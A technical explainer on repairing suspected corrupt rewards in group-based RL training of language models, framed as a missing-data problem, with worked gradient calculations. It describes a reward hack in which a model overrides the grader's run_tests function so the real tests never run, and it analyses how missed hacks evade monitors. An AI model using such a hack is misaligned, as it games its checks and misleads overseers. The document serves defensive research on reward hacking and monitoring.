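# Replacing Suspected Corrupt Rewards in Group-Based Reinforcement Learning: How Deletion, Mean Imputation and Random Replacement Bias the Policy Gradient

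## How group-based training turns a corrupt reward into an update

In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward responses become more likely. For large language models, the scoring procedure is often a program, such as a set of unit tests for code or a check on the final answer to a math problem. This variant is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). These programs don't check everything the task requires, so a model can produce a response that passes without doing the task, and training then makes that response more common. Researchers call this reward hacking.

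Developers can run a monitor during training to flag suspicious responses. A flag is a reason to distrust a response's reward, but it doesn't provide a better one, so developers still have to decide what the algorithm should do with that response. The effect of their decision depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into changes in the model.

### The policy gradient

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model produces y when given x. The literature calls the model the *policy*. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, simplify matters by treating the whole response as a single action, and the same simplification serves here. Training tries to raise the expected reward, J = Σ π(y | x) r(y), where the sum runs over all possible responses. Only π depends on the model's parameters, and the gradient of π equals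 π times the gradient of log π, so

∇J = E[ r(y) ∇log π(y | x) ].

The expectation is over responses that the model samples, so a trainer can estimate it by sampling a few and averaging. ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and the reward sets how far to move along it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as reward-weighted maximum likelihood, in which the model trains on its own outputs as if they were examples to copy, each weighted by its reward.

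With raw rewards of 0 and 1, a failure contributes nothing to this average and every success contributes a push upward, so the estimate is noisy. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward. The probabilities of all responses sum to one for any parameters, so the average of ∇log π is zero. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged if it does not depend on the sampled response, and that it also reduces the noise. The difference r − b is called the *advantage*. A policy gradient step raises the log-probability of sampled responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

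A replacement reward given only to suspicious responses can change the expected gradient because, unlike a valid baseline, it varies with the response.

### Group Relative Policy Optimization

The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict the baseline. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek did away with that network in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) calls GRPO a dominant paradigm for RLVR. For each prompt the model samples a *group* of K responses (64 in *DeepSeekMath*), the grader scores them, and the mean reward of the group, r̄, serves as the baseline. Two forms of the advantage are in use:

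- the *centered advantage*, A = r − r̄;
- the *normalized advantage*, A = (r − r̄)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

*DeepSeekMath* used the normalized form. Every token of a response receives the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish a line of code that exploits the reward from the legitimate lines around it. If all K rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

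GRPO also uses PPO's clipping. When a trainer takes several steps on one batch, clipping stops a token from contributing to the policy gradient once its probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the direction its advantage favors. No probability has moved before the first step, so clipping has no effect on that step and the plain policy gradient applies. DeepSeek's own run took only one step per batch. GRPO normally also penalizes drift from a reference model, but this penalty does not depend on the rewards.

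The group mean is a slightly flawed baseline because it includes the response's own reward and so depends on the response. Comparing each response with the mean of the other K − 1 rewards removes this dependence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the result is the centered advantage times K/(K − 1). This factor is the same for every response, so it changes the size of the step but not its direction.

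Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, has a more serious effect. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that it gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. In a group of eight with one success, σ is 0.33, so the division triples the advantages; in an evenly split group, σ is 0.5, so it doubles them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, goes further, stating that nearly decided prompts receive larger advantages than evenly split ones. The lone success does have a larger normalized advantage, 2.65 against 1 in the even group, but the average size of an advantage across its group is smaller, 0.66 against 1.

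Liu and colleagues proposed a variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), that keeps the centered advantage but doesn't divide it by σ. It also drops GRPO's division of each response's loss by its length, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers. How much the division by σ matters for ordinary accuracy is uncertain. Xiong and colleagues, training on mathematics problems, found that normalizing rewards made little difference, and that most of GRPO's lead over the plain policy gradient came from ignoring prompts where every response was wrong. The two forms also respond differently to corrupt rewards, independently of difficulty. Centered advantages are linear in the rewards, so changing one reward changes each advantage in the group by a fixed multiple of that change. With normalization, changing one reward also changes σ, which rescales every advantage in the group.

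### Recorded rewards, true rewards and flags

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a coding environment in which a model can earn a corrupt reward. A small model, Qwen3-4B, receives a LeetCode programming exercise and is told that its solution "will be evaluated by calling a function called run_tests()". The grader runs the model's code and calls that function. If the response defines its own run_tests, that definition replaces the grader's and the real tests never run. The function can contain only a bare return statement, or it can print a few outputs without comparing them to anything. The response still receives 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles, the same as a correct solution.

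The *recorded reward* of a response is the reward the training system gave it, which here comes from whichever version of run_tests the grader called. Its *true reward* is the one it would get from a check that cannot be fooled. Strictly, no such check exists, but in this environment the exercise's full original test suite is a fair substitute. A *hack* is a response with a high recorded reward and a low true reward. *Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 blog post that described the environment earlier, uses a matching rule, under which a response is a hack if its code passes its own run_tests and fails the real one.

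Under this definition, a response that overwrites run_tests but also solves the exercise is not a hack, because its true reward is high. Wong and colleagues put such responses in a separate category. A response that writes its own tests but fails them is not a hack either. It gets no reward for correctness and counts as a failure.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* that a stronger check usually exists but costs too much to run on everything the model writes. A monitor is a cheaper substitute. Wong and colleagues used two kinds: a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and a judge, which is another language model that reads the response. Each returns a score, which is compared with a threshold to decide whether the response gets a *flag*, a mark that its recorded reward is suspect.

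A *false positive* is a flag on a response that is not a hack. The correct solution that needlessly redefines run_tests could easily be one. A *missed hack* is a hack without a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more hacks but also produces more false positives. Wong and colleagues usually set it so that the monitor flagged 5% of the honest responses in a validation set. Misses can be systematic as well as the result of a noisy score. In the set-up of *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), the monitor flags some hacks but never flags those of a certain kind.

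### A group of eight

Suppose the model answers one exercise eight times (K = 8). Two answers are correct, three are hacks, and three are plain failures. The monitor flags two of the hacks and no other answers. To keep the numbers small, we give a pass a reward of 1 and a failure 0. The environment's actual rewards of 3.5 and 0.5 would make each centered advantage three times as large and leave the normalized advantages unchanged.

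The recorded rewards are 1 for the correct answers and the hacks, and 0 for the failures, so their mean is 5/8 = 0.625. The true rewards are 1 for the two correct answers and 0 for everything else, with a mean of 2/8 = 0.25. Subtracting each mean gives the centered advantages:

| Responses | Number | Recorded reward | True reward | Advantage from recorded rewards | Advantage from true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
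| Correct answers | 2 | 1 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.75 |
| Hacks (two flagged, one missed) | 3 | 1 | 0 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Failures | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The recorded rewards push the model toward hacks as strongly as toward correct answers, whereas the true rewards would push it away from hacks. The corruption also affects the five responses whose own rewards are accurate, because the hacks raise the group mean. The higher mean halves the advantage of the correct answers and makes the push against honest failures two and a half times as strong. Any number that the trainer substitutes for a hack's reward also enters the mean, so it changes the advantage of every other response in the group.

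To compare repairs it helps to have a single figure for how far a group's update favors hacking. Li and colleagues use the sum of the advantages of all hacks in a group, divided by K, and add this up over the groups in a batch. For a single group, call it the *hack mass*. It is positive when the update favors hacks. In the example,

- with recorded rewards, the hack mass is 3 × 0.375 / 8 = +0.141;
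- with true rewards, it is 3 × (−0.25) / 8 = −0.094.

Normalized advantages give +0.290 and −0.217, which have the same signs as the unnormalized results. These figures use a σ computed by dividing by K. Some implementations divide by K − 1, which moves both figures slightly closer to zero.

A very simple model gives a reason to use the hack mass rather than the advantage of a typical hack. The model has one adjustable number for each kind of response, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Let p be the current probability of a hack. Raising the number for hacks by a small amount δ raises the log-probability of every hack by (1 − p)δ and lowers that of every other response by pδ. To get the update to that number, we therefore multiply each advantage by (1 − p) for a hack or −p for any other response, then average over the group. The result equals the hack mass minus p times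 the mean advantage. Centered advantages have a mean of zero, so the update is exactly the hack mass.

A real network has no separate parameter for hacking. Hacks differ from one another and share most of their code with honest answers, so an update that changes the probability of one response also affects others. Hack mass still seems to be informative in this setting. Li and colleagues computed it at the start of 39 training runs under various schemes for checking and correcting rewards. Its sign correctly predicted whether training would suppress hacking in 33 of them, and in 13 of the 16 for which they had registered the prediction beforehand. Its size was a poorer guide, since a scheme that achieved a better hack mass on fixed batches did worse in actual training. It therefore seems safest to treat the sign as informative and to be wary of small differences in size.

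The composition of the group matters as much as the number of hacks in it. Suppose the model cannot solve an exercise, and one of its eight responses is a hack while the other seven are failures. The true rewards are all zero and should produce no update. The recorded rewards give the hack an advantage of +0.875, more than twice what each hack receives in the running example, because no correct answers or other hacks raise the mean. Li and colleagues make the general point that an uncaught hack is reinforced most strongly when few other responses in its group pass.

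The trainer in the running example has no access to the columns that refer to true rewards. It has only the group's six unflagged rewards (three 1s and three 0s, with the missed hack among the 1s) and two flagged ones. The trainer can leave out the flagged responses, replace their rewards with an average, draw replacements at random from the unflagged rewards in the group, assign a fixed low reward or a penalty, audit some responses at random and scale up the corrections, or estimate the true rewards from the monitor's error rates or with a model.

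## A flagged reward as a missing value

We can treat the true reward of a flagged response as a missing value, a problem that survey researchers and medical statisticians have long dealt with. When a respondent leaves the income question blank or a patient drops out of a trial, the analyst can delete the case, fill in a number, or try to model why the value is missing. Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) gave conditions under which an analyst can safely ignore the process that made values missing. We can use the same conditions to judge repairs to a corrupt reward.

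### Rubin's framework

Rubin treated the gaps in a dataset as random variables with a distribution of their own. Let Y stand for the complete data, including the values nobody saw, and let M be a list of indicators showing which entries are missing. The *missingness mechanism* is the rule, possibly random, that decides M. It takes the form of a conditional probability, P(M | Y). Statisticians sort mechanisms into three classes:

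- *Missing completely at random* (MCAR): the probability of a gap does not depend on any of the data.
- *Missing at random* (MAR): the probability of a gap can depend on the observed data but, given those, does not depend on the missing values.
- *Missing not at random* (MNAR): the probability of a gap depends on the missing values even after the analyst takes the observed data into account.

The textbook chapter *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the three terms with a weighing scale. If the batteries run out, the lost weights are MCAR. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and someone noted the surface each time, the lost weights are MAR. If the scale fails more often under heavy objects, the lost weights are MNAR, and the average of the recorded weights is too low.

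The definitions of these terms have changed since 1976. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that Rubin's paper did not mention MCAR and that his definition of MAR concerned only the pattern of missing values that occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern and dataset that could have occurred. Reinforcement learning requires this stronger condition, because the bias of a gradient estimate is a property of its average over repeated samples.

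Rubin's central result concerns when a mechanism is *ignorable*. Suppose an analyst has a model f_θ(Y) of the data and a model g_φ(M | Y) of the mechanism, where θ and φ are unknown parameters. To get the likelihood of what the analyst actually saw, we integrate over the possible missing values:

L(θ, φ) = ∫ f_θ(Y) g_φ(M | Y) dY_mis.

Under MAR, g has the same value for every possible Y_mis, so it comes out of the integral:

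L(θ, φ) = g_φ(M | Y_obs) × ∫ f_θ(Y) dY_mis.

Now θ appears only in the second factor. If θ and φ are also distinct, meaning that the value of one does not restrict the value of the other, the analyst can estimate θ without modeling the mechanism.

Seaman and colleagues warn that practitioners may take "ignorable" to mean they can forget that data are missing. The result applies to likelihood-based inference, with a model that includes the observed variables that affect missingness. It doesn't extend to a plain average of the observed values, which in general is unbiased only under MCAR.

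### The true reward as the missing entry

For response i to a prompt x, let y_i be the text, T_i the true reward, and F_i the flag, which is 1 if the monitor flagged the response and 0 otherwise. T_i may be missing, and F_i is its missingness indicator. The observed data are the prompt, the text of every response in the group, and the rewards of the unflagged responses.

The first principle in the National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) is to check that the missing value is meaningful. In an AIDS trial, the next blood count is meaningful for a patient who has moved away, but less clearly so for one who has died. A flagged answer to a programming exercise passes this check because the full test suite would return a result if someone ran it. Treating a flagged reward as a missing value is harder to defend for tasks where nobody could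 say what the correct score would be.

Researchers have already applied Rubin's classes to reinforcement learning, but mostly to gaps in the *state*, the description of the situation in which a system acts. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) explicitly assumes that rewards are observed. It also notes that the values a learning system fills in affect what data it collects later, a complication that most surveys don't have. Repaired rewards have the same effect, because they change the model that writes the next group of responses.

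Missing values differ from censored and misclassified ones. A value is censored when the analyst knows only a range that contains it, such as the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a study ends. A suspect reward can also be censored. If the reward is the fraction of tests passed and cheating can only raise it, a flagged 0.6 means that the true reward is at most 0.6. This bound is useless for pass-or-fail rewards, because a flagged pass already has the highest possible reward.

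A value is misclassified when it is recorded incorrectly and nothing marks it as wrong. Every hacked reward starts out misclassified. Flagging it makes it a missing value, and a false positive does the same to a correct reward. If a hack is missed, its reward stays misclassified. Rubin's framework does not cover this case because it assumes that observed values are correct.

The group of eight from the previous section, in which the monitor flagged two of the three hacks, has both problems. The mean true reward of the whole group is 0.25. Among the six unflagged responses it is 2/6, or 0.33, because the monitor removed two zeros. The mean *recorded* reward of those six, the *unflagged mean* u, is 3/6, or 0.5, because the missed hack counts as a success. Missingness therefore accounts for 0.08 of the error in u and misclassification for 0.17. Even a perfect method for missing data would correct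 only the 0.08.

### Three ways to lose a reward

Suppose that the grading server sometimes fails and loses the rewards of the responses it was grading. If the failures are unrelated to the responses, the lost rewards are MCAR. An outage that removed two of the eight true rewards at random would leave six whose mean was 0.25 on average, the same as for the full group. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates incomplete benchmark results and treats empty answers caused by slow connections and rate limits as MCAR. To simulate MNAR, it hides incorrect answers. Rewards lost in a real outage may not be MCAR, for example if the grader times out on slow programs and slow programs are more often wrong.

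A second monitor might flag every response whose code contains the string "def run_tests". The text alone determines the flag, so given the text, the probability of a flag is either 0 or 1, whether the true reward is high or low. The rewards are therefore MAR. The National Research Council describes a trial of two blood-pressure drugs with a similar rule. Patients whose diastolic pressure went above 110 at either of two visits had to leave the blinded phase, and 94 of 429 did. Their later readings were MAR because the decision depended on a reading that the researchers had recorded. Flags that depend on the other rewards in the group can also be MAR, such as when a rule flags any response that passes when all its siblings fail.

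If a judge that is good at telling hacks from correct answers replaces the string rule, its flags will be more common where the true reward is low. The rewards are still MAR if the judge reads only the prompt and the response, because its verdict on a given text would be the same whichever true reward the full test suite went on to reveal. They would be MNAR given the text if the judge had also seen the results of hidden tests that the trainer lacked, because its flags could then depend on the true reward itself. Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-MDPs*, call a mechanism *self-censoring* when the probability that a value is missing depends on that value.

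### The class depends on what the trainer conditions on

The same judge can therefore produce MAR or MNAR rewards, depending on what the trainer conditions on. The National Research Council notes that the MAR assumption changes with the additional variables in the analysis, and recommends measuring variables that predict both the missing values and whether they are missing. For flagged rewards, the main choice is whether to condition on the prompt alone or on the text as well.

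| What makes the reward missing | Class given only the prompt | Class given the prompt and the text | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random grader outage | MCAR | MCAR | Yes |
| Rule that flags a certain string | MNAR if the string is related to correctness | MAR | No |
| Judge that reads the text and always gives the same text the same verdict | MNAR | MAR | No |
| Judge that has also seen hidden test results | MNAR | MNAR | No |

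A group mean uses only the prompt. It pools responses because they answer the same question and takes no account of what they say. Let s be the proportion of responses to this prompt with a true reward of 1. Let q₁ be the probability that the monitor flags one of these, and q₀ the probability that it flags a response with a true reward of 0. By Bayes' rule, the average true reward of the flagged responses is

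P(T = 1 | F = 1, x) = q₁s / (q₁s + q₀(1 − s)).

Unless s is 0 or 1, this equals s only when q₁ = q₀, meaning the flag carries no information about the true reward. An informative flag is therefore always MNAR given only the prompt.

Flagged responses can have a lower or higher average true reward than their siblings, so knowing that the rewards are MNAR doesn't tell a trainer whether the group mean is too high or too low. According to the formula, the flagged average is lower only when q₀ is larger than q₁. It is lower in the group of eight, at 0 against 0.33, but a good hack detector can fail to meet that condition. Suppose a hard prompt gets 1,000 responses, of which 380 are correct, 600 are honest failures and 20 are hacks. The monitor checks only the responses that passed, and flags 18 of the hacks and 19 (5%) of the correct answers. The 37 flagged responses have an average true reward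 of 19/37, or 0.51, compared with 0.38 for all 1,000. Their average is higher because the monitor never checked the honest failures, which make up most of the sample. It is still much lower than the average for the other passing responses, nearly all of which are correct.

Conditioning on the text avoids this problem but creates another. Most methods for MAR data also need *overlap*, which means that every kind of response must have some chance of having its reward observed. The National Research Council writes this as P(R = 1 | X, V) > 0, where R = 1 means that the outcome was observed and X and V are the variables in the analysis. A deterministic flag violates this condition. Under the string rule, the trainer never uses the reward of a response that defines run_tests. The unflagged rewards would look the same whether all such responses were hacks or all were correct solutions with a superfluous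 function. A model trained on unflagged responses could still estimate rewards for the flagged ones, but only by extrapolating to a kind of text absent from its training data.

Without some other check, there is no overlap for hacks under any monitor, even a noisy one that leaves some hacks unflagged. When the monitor misses a hack, the trainer sees the recorded reward of 1, so the true reward stays hidden whether or not the hack is caught.

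The trainer generally cannot verify the MAR assumption from the training data either, because an MNAR explanation may fit the observed data equally well (Morikawa, Kano and Sugasawa, 2026, *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random*). Morikawa et al. study a weaker condition that still allows valid likelihood-based estimates, but it doesn't help with individual responses. The weaker condition is equivalent to MAR when an observation is either complete or incomplete in only one way, which is the case for a single reward because it is either present or missing.

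### The objection that nothing is missing

One objection to treating a flagged reward as missing is that it discards two pieces of information. Unlike a response left ungraded by an outage, a flagged response has a recorded reward, and the flag itself is evidence about the true reward. If flags were always right, every flagged response would have a true reward of 0, and the trainer would have nothing to impute.

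Statisticians have made a similar objection to discarding doubtful measurements. Blackwell, Honaker and King (2015), in *A Unified Approach to Measurement Error and Missing Data*, place measurements on a continuum from values observed without error to missing values, which they treat as measurements with infinite error variance. Most doubtful values lie in between. They argue that deleting these values and imputing new ones introduces no bias if the usual missing-at-random (MAR) assumption holds, but wastes information because the true value is probably near the recorded one. Their method, *multiple overimputation*, replaces each doubtful value with several draws from a distribution that combines the recorded value with predictions from the rest of the data.

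The objection holds for repairs that erase the recorded reward and ignore the flag, but Rubin's framework requires neither. The trainer can treat the true reward as missing and keep the recorded reward as an observed variable. In the example with 1,000 responses, a trainer who knew the monitor's error rates and the number of hacks could calculate that a flagged pass has an expected true reward of 0.51. That is a better estimate than the recorded 1 or the average of 0.38 over all responses.

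The expected true reward of a flagged pass is hard to estimate because it depends on the proportion of hacks, which changes as the model trains. Suppose that hacks become more common, so that 200 of the 1,000 responses are hacks and 420 are failures, and that the monitor's error rates stay the same. The monitor now flags 180 hacks and 19 correct answers, and the expected true reward of a flagged pass falls from 0.51 to 0.10. A validation set can supply the error rates, at least for hacks like those it contains, but not the current proportion of hacks.

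Multiple overimputation needs outside information too. Blackwell, Honaker and King (2017), in a companion article with the same main title, assume either that the recorded value is an unbiased proxy for the true one or that the analyst can know or estimate the distribution of the errors. A 0-or-1 recorded reward cannot be an unbiased proxy for a 0-or-1 true reward unless it is always right, because every error on a true 0 is upward. Their method also assumes that, given the observed data, the decision to distrust a value does not depend on the true value, though it may depend on the recorded one. A monitor that flags 90% of hacks and 5% of correct answers breaks this condition if the analysis leaves out the text, because the hacks and correct answers have the same recorded reward.

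Another approach is to accept that the rewards are MNAR and either model the mechanism or work around it. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, do this for records of past decisions, such as hospital treatments, where the chance that a reward was recorded depends on the reward itself. They use the next state as a *shadow variable*, which is related to the reward but gives no further information about whether the reward was recorded once the reward, current state and action are known. For example, a patient's later laboratory results reflect how well the treatment worked even if the patient skipped the questionnaire that would have supplied the reward. The method uses the cases with recorded rewards to learn a function of the state, action and next state whose average equals the reward, then applies it to the cases with missing rewards.

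Correcting for missing rewards can make a large difference. Wei and colleagues tested their method on 13,943 intensive-care stays by hiding some of the known rewards and estimating the value of a treatment policy. With 20% of rewards hidden, their estimate was off by 0.05, compared with 1.59 for a method that ignored the missingness and 3.27 for ordinary imputation. With 80% hidden, the errors were 2.66, 9.44 and 17.70, respectively.

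This success does not carry over directly to flagged rewards. When training treats a whole response as a single action that ends the episode, there is no next state to use as the shadow variable. The recorded reward cannot replace it, because a shadow variable must not predict the flag once the true reward is fixed. In the group of eight, six responses have a true reward of 0, and the monitor flagged two of the three with a high recorded reward but none of the three with a low one. Wei and colleagues also assume a strong form of overlap, in which every combination of state, action and reward has some chance of being recorded. The true reward of a hack has no such chance unless the trainer creates one, for example by auditing a random sample of flagged responses.

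## What any replacement value does to the gradient

Almost every repair replaces a suspect reward with some number, and deleting the response has the same effect as replacing its reward with one particular number. One short calculation therefore covers all the repairs when advantages are centered.

### Comparing flagged responses with their siblings

Let f be the fraction of a group that the monitor flagged, u the unflagged mean, and v the mean of the values that the trainer gives the flagged responses. After the repair, the group mean is

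m = (1 − f)u + fv = u + f(v − u).

Subtracting m from v gives the average advantage of the flagged responses:

v − m = (1 − f)(v − u).

An unflagged response with recorded reward r gets

r − m = r − u − f(v − u).

The sign of v − u therefore determines whether the update raises or lowers the probability of flagged responses on average. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, suspect that advantages with the wrong sign cause much reward hacking. In a toy problem with eight actions, two had the highest advantages under a flawed reward but negative advantages under the true one, and training with centered advantages converged on those two.

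Whether a replacement value pushes flagged responses up or down depends on u. A value of 0.5 pushes them down in a group where u is 0.9 and up in a group where u is 0.1. Because u comes from only a few rewards, it also varies by chance. In *One Offset, Two Directions*, Zhou, Liu and Chen (2026) divide groups by solution strategy and call the difference between a subgroup's mean and the group mean the *subgroup offset*. For flagged responses, this offset is (1 − f)(v − u). With eight pass-or-fail rewards in a subgroup, they give its standard error as up to 0.18. The same reasoning gives up to 0.20 for the mean of six unflagged rewards, so a replacement value close to the model's usual pass rate will be above u in some groups and below it in others.

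Lowering v also raises the advantage of every unflagged response, including any missed hacks. Reducing v by 0.1 lowers the advantage of each flagged response by 0.1(1 − f) and raises that of each unflagged response by 0.1f.

### The error against the true-reward update

Let t be the mean true reward of the flagged responses and u* that of the unflagged ones. With true rewards throughout, the flagged responses would have an average advantage of (1 − f)(t − u*). Subtracting this from (1 − f)(v − u) gives the error of the repair:

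error on flagged responses = (1 − f)[(v − t) − (u − u*)].

The term v − t is the error in the replacement value, and u − u* is the error in the unreplaced rewards. Missed hacks make u − u* positive, which raises the standard that flagged responses are compared against, so those responses fare worse at any given v.

Replacing flagged rewards with the unflagged mean (v = u) gives flagged responses an average advantage of zero. The error in that average is (1 − f)(u* − t), which is zero only if flagged and unflagged responses are equally good on average. The replacement is too high when the flagged responses are truly worse on average than the unflagged ones, and too low when they are better.

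The same monitor can produce both errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses to a hard prompt, treated as one large group, suppose there are 20 hacks. The flagged responses then have a mean true reward of 0.51, against 0.37 for the rest, so filling in u is too harsh by 0.13. With 200 hacks, the means are 0.10 and 0.45, and filling in u is too lenient by 0.28.

An unflagged response with a correct reward has an error too, equal to the error in the group mean with its sign reversed:

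error on a correctly scored response = −[f(v − t) + (1 − f)(u − u*)].

If the monitor misses no hacks, u = u* and both errors are zero when v = t. If it misses one, no single value removes both errors. In the group of eight, f = 0.25, u = 0.5, u* = 0.33 and t = 0. A replacement of 0.17 gives the flagged hacks their correct advantage of −0.25 but leaves the group mean too high. A replacement of −0.5 corrects the group mean, and therefore the advantages of the correct answers and honest failures, but only by over-penalizing the two flagged hacks to offset the one the monitor missed.

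These errors do not average out over more samples. If v is a fixed number and each flag depends only on the response, the repair defines a different reward function. Centering on the group mean only rescales the expected update, so the expected update is (K − 1)/K times the gradient of the expected *repaired* reward. Sampling more responses gives a better estimate of that gradient, which may differ from the true one.

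### The group of eight under each repair

The group has two correct answers, three hacks and three failures, and the monitor flagged two of the hacks. The table applies the formulas to the main repairs. The *reflected penalty* is 2b − a, which equals −1 here, where a is the reward for passing and b is the reward for failing.

| Repair | v | Flagged responses | Unflagged passes | Failures | Hack mass |
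|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 | −0.625 | +0.141 |
| Group mean, including suspect rewards | 0.625 | +0.094 | +0.469 | −0.531 | +0.082 |
| Deletion, or unflagged mean | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.063 |
| Fill with 0 | 0 | −0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.016 |
| Reflected penalty | −1 | −1.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 | −0.172 |
| Deletion, flags on one hack and one correct answer | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.125 |

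The three middle columns give the advantage of each response. For comparison, with true rewards every hack would have an advantage of −0.25, and the hack mass would be −0.094.

Deletion and replacement with the unflagged mean, u, share a row because they give the same policy gradient. Filling in u leaves the group mean at u, so the flagged responses have zero advantage and contribute nothing to the gradient. This assumes that the trainer still divides the loss by eight after deletion. Dividing by the six remaining responses makes the whole update a third larger. A random draw from the unflagged responses also averages u, so it gives the same advantages on average.

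Replacing the suspect rewards with the group mean leaves the flagged hacks with a positive advantage, because those rewards helped raise the mean from 0.5 to 0.625. Deletion and the unflagged mean remove the push toward the flagged hacks, but the missed hack then has a larger advantage than it had with no repair, which keeps the hacks' total advantage positive. That total becomes negative only if the replacement is below 0.1. Even zero, the true reward of both flagged hacks, makes it only slightly negative.

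The reflected penalty makes the hack mass more negative than true rewards would, while the missed hack's advantage rises to +0.875. Adding the caught and missed hacks' advantages together assumes that discouraging one hack discourages another equally. Li and colleagues tested a version of this assumption on frozen batches in which an audit had caught only some of the hacks. They shuffled the advantages among the hacks in each group, which left the hack mass unchanged, but the estimated first-order effect on the probability of hacking changed by about one to two times its average size. The effect therefore depends on which hacks the monitor catches as well as how many, and the problem grows over many updates if the monitor always misses the same kind.

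In the table's last row, the monitor again flags two passing responses, but one of them is a correct answer. The recorded rewards are the same as before, so u, v and every computed advantage are unchanged. The hack mass doubles, from +0.063 to +0.125, because two hacks are now among the unflagged passes. Only one correct answer is left there, so the update favors hacks twice as strongly as correct answers. Deletion has made the balance worse than it was with no repair, when three hacks and two correct answers shared the same advantage, a ratio of 1.5.

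The error formula gives −0.25 for this row, so deletion is too harsh on the flagged responses on average. That average combines two opposite errors. The flagged hack gets 0 instead of −0.25, and the flagged correct answer gets 0 instead of +0.75.

### How much a lower value helps

The last row suggests that the benefit of a low replacement value depends on how well the monitor separates hacks from everything else. Suppose a group of K responses contains h hacks. Let q_h be the fraction of hacks that the monitor flags and q_n the fraction of other responses that it flags. If the trainer lowers v by d, each flagged hack loses (1 − f)d and each missed hack gains fd. Adding these up over all the hacks gives a net loss of hd(q_h − f). Since f is the average of q_h and q_n, weighted by the numbers of responses, this simplifies, and after division by K

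fall in hack mass = d × h(K − h)(q_h − q_n)/K².

Li and colleagues proved the special case of a reliable audit of the whole group, where q_h = 1 and q_n = 0. For an imperfect monitor, the benefit of lowering v is proportional to q_h − q_n. With both flags on hacks, q_h is 2/3 and q_n is 0, so lowering v by 1 reduces the hack mass by 0.156. With one flag on a correct answer, q_h is 1/3 and q_n is 1/5, so the reduction is only 0.031. Even the reflected penalty would then leave a hack mass of +0.078. If a monitor flags hacks less often than other responses, lowering v increases the hack mass.

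*Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches a similar condition for noisy graders. It defines J as the rate at which a grader accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Noise mostly slows learning when J is positive, but if J is zero or negative, further training stalls or makes the model worse. A positive J does not rule out hacking, though. In the group of eight, the two correct answers and three of the six wrong ones are recorded as correct, so J = 0.5, yet the hack mass is positive. Because J averages over all wrong answers, it does not reflect that every error falls on a hack.

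### When corrections are random

So far the flags have been fixed. When a trainer audits responses at random, the update depends on which ones it happens to pick. Li and colleagues analyze this case for one batch with fixed responses. The trainer audits passing response i with probability π_i. If the audit reveals a hack, the response's reward changes from a to c_i; if not, nothing changes. The expected reward of a hack is therefore

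E[r_i] = a + π_i(c_i − a).

A centered advantage is a reward minus an average of rewards, so its expected value depends only on the expected rewards. This gives the paper's Lemma 1, which states that with centered advantages, the expected policy gradient depends on the audit design only through the product π_i(c_i − a) for each hack. The audits need not be independent, so checking whole groups together gives the same expected gradient as checking responses one by one, if each hack has the same chance of an audit and the same correction under both methods. The noise in the gradient can still differ.

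Under the lemma, a trainer can audit less often by penalizing caught hacks more. In the group of eight, auditing every pass and giving hacks a reward of 0 changes each hack's reward by −1. Auditing half of the time and giving caught hacks −1 changes it by −2 with probability one half, so the average change is also −1. Both designs have an expected hack mass of −0.094, the same as under the true rewards.

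The same argument works for a monitor whose flags are random, provided that the replacement value does not depend on which responses the monitor flags. Each response, hack or not, then contributes its probability of being flagged times the change in its reward. The mean reward of the unflagged responses does not meet this condition because it depends on which other responses in the group are flagged.

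### Why dividing by the standard deviation breaks these results

In a single group with known flags, normalization divides every advantage by the same positive number, so the signs in the table stay the same and v − u still determines the direction for flagged responses. Normalization does change the sizes, by a factor that depends on v, because σ depends on v. Replacing the reflected penalty of −1 with −10 makes the centered hack mass about nine times as large, but the normalized mass only 1.6 times as large.

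Averages over random corrections suffer more, because σ varies with the outcome and outcomes with a small σ get extra weight. In the group of eight, three audit designs have the same average correction of −1 per hack:

| Audit design | Reward of a caught hack | Expected hack mass, centered | Expected hack mass, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pass, always | 0 | −0.094 | −0.217 |
| Each pass independently, with probability ½ | −1 | −0.094 | −0.107 |
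| All passes together, with probability ½ | −1 | −0.094 | −0.065 |

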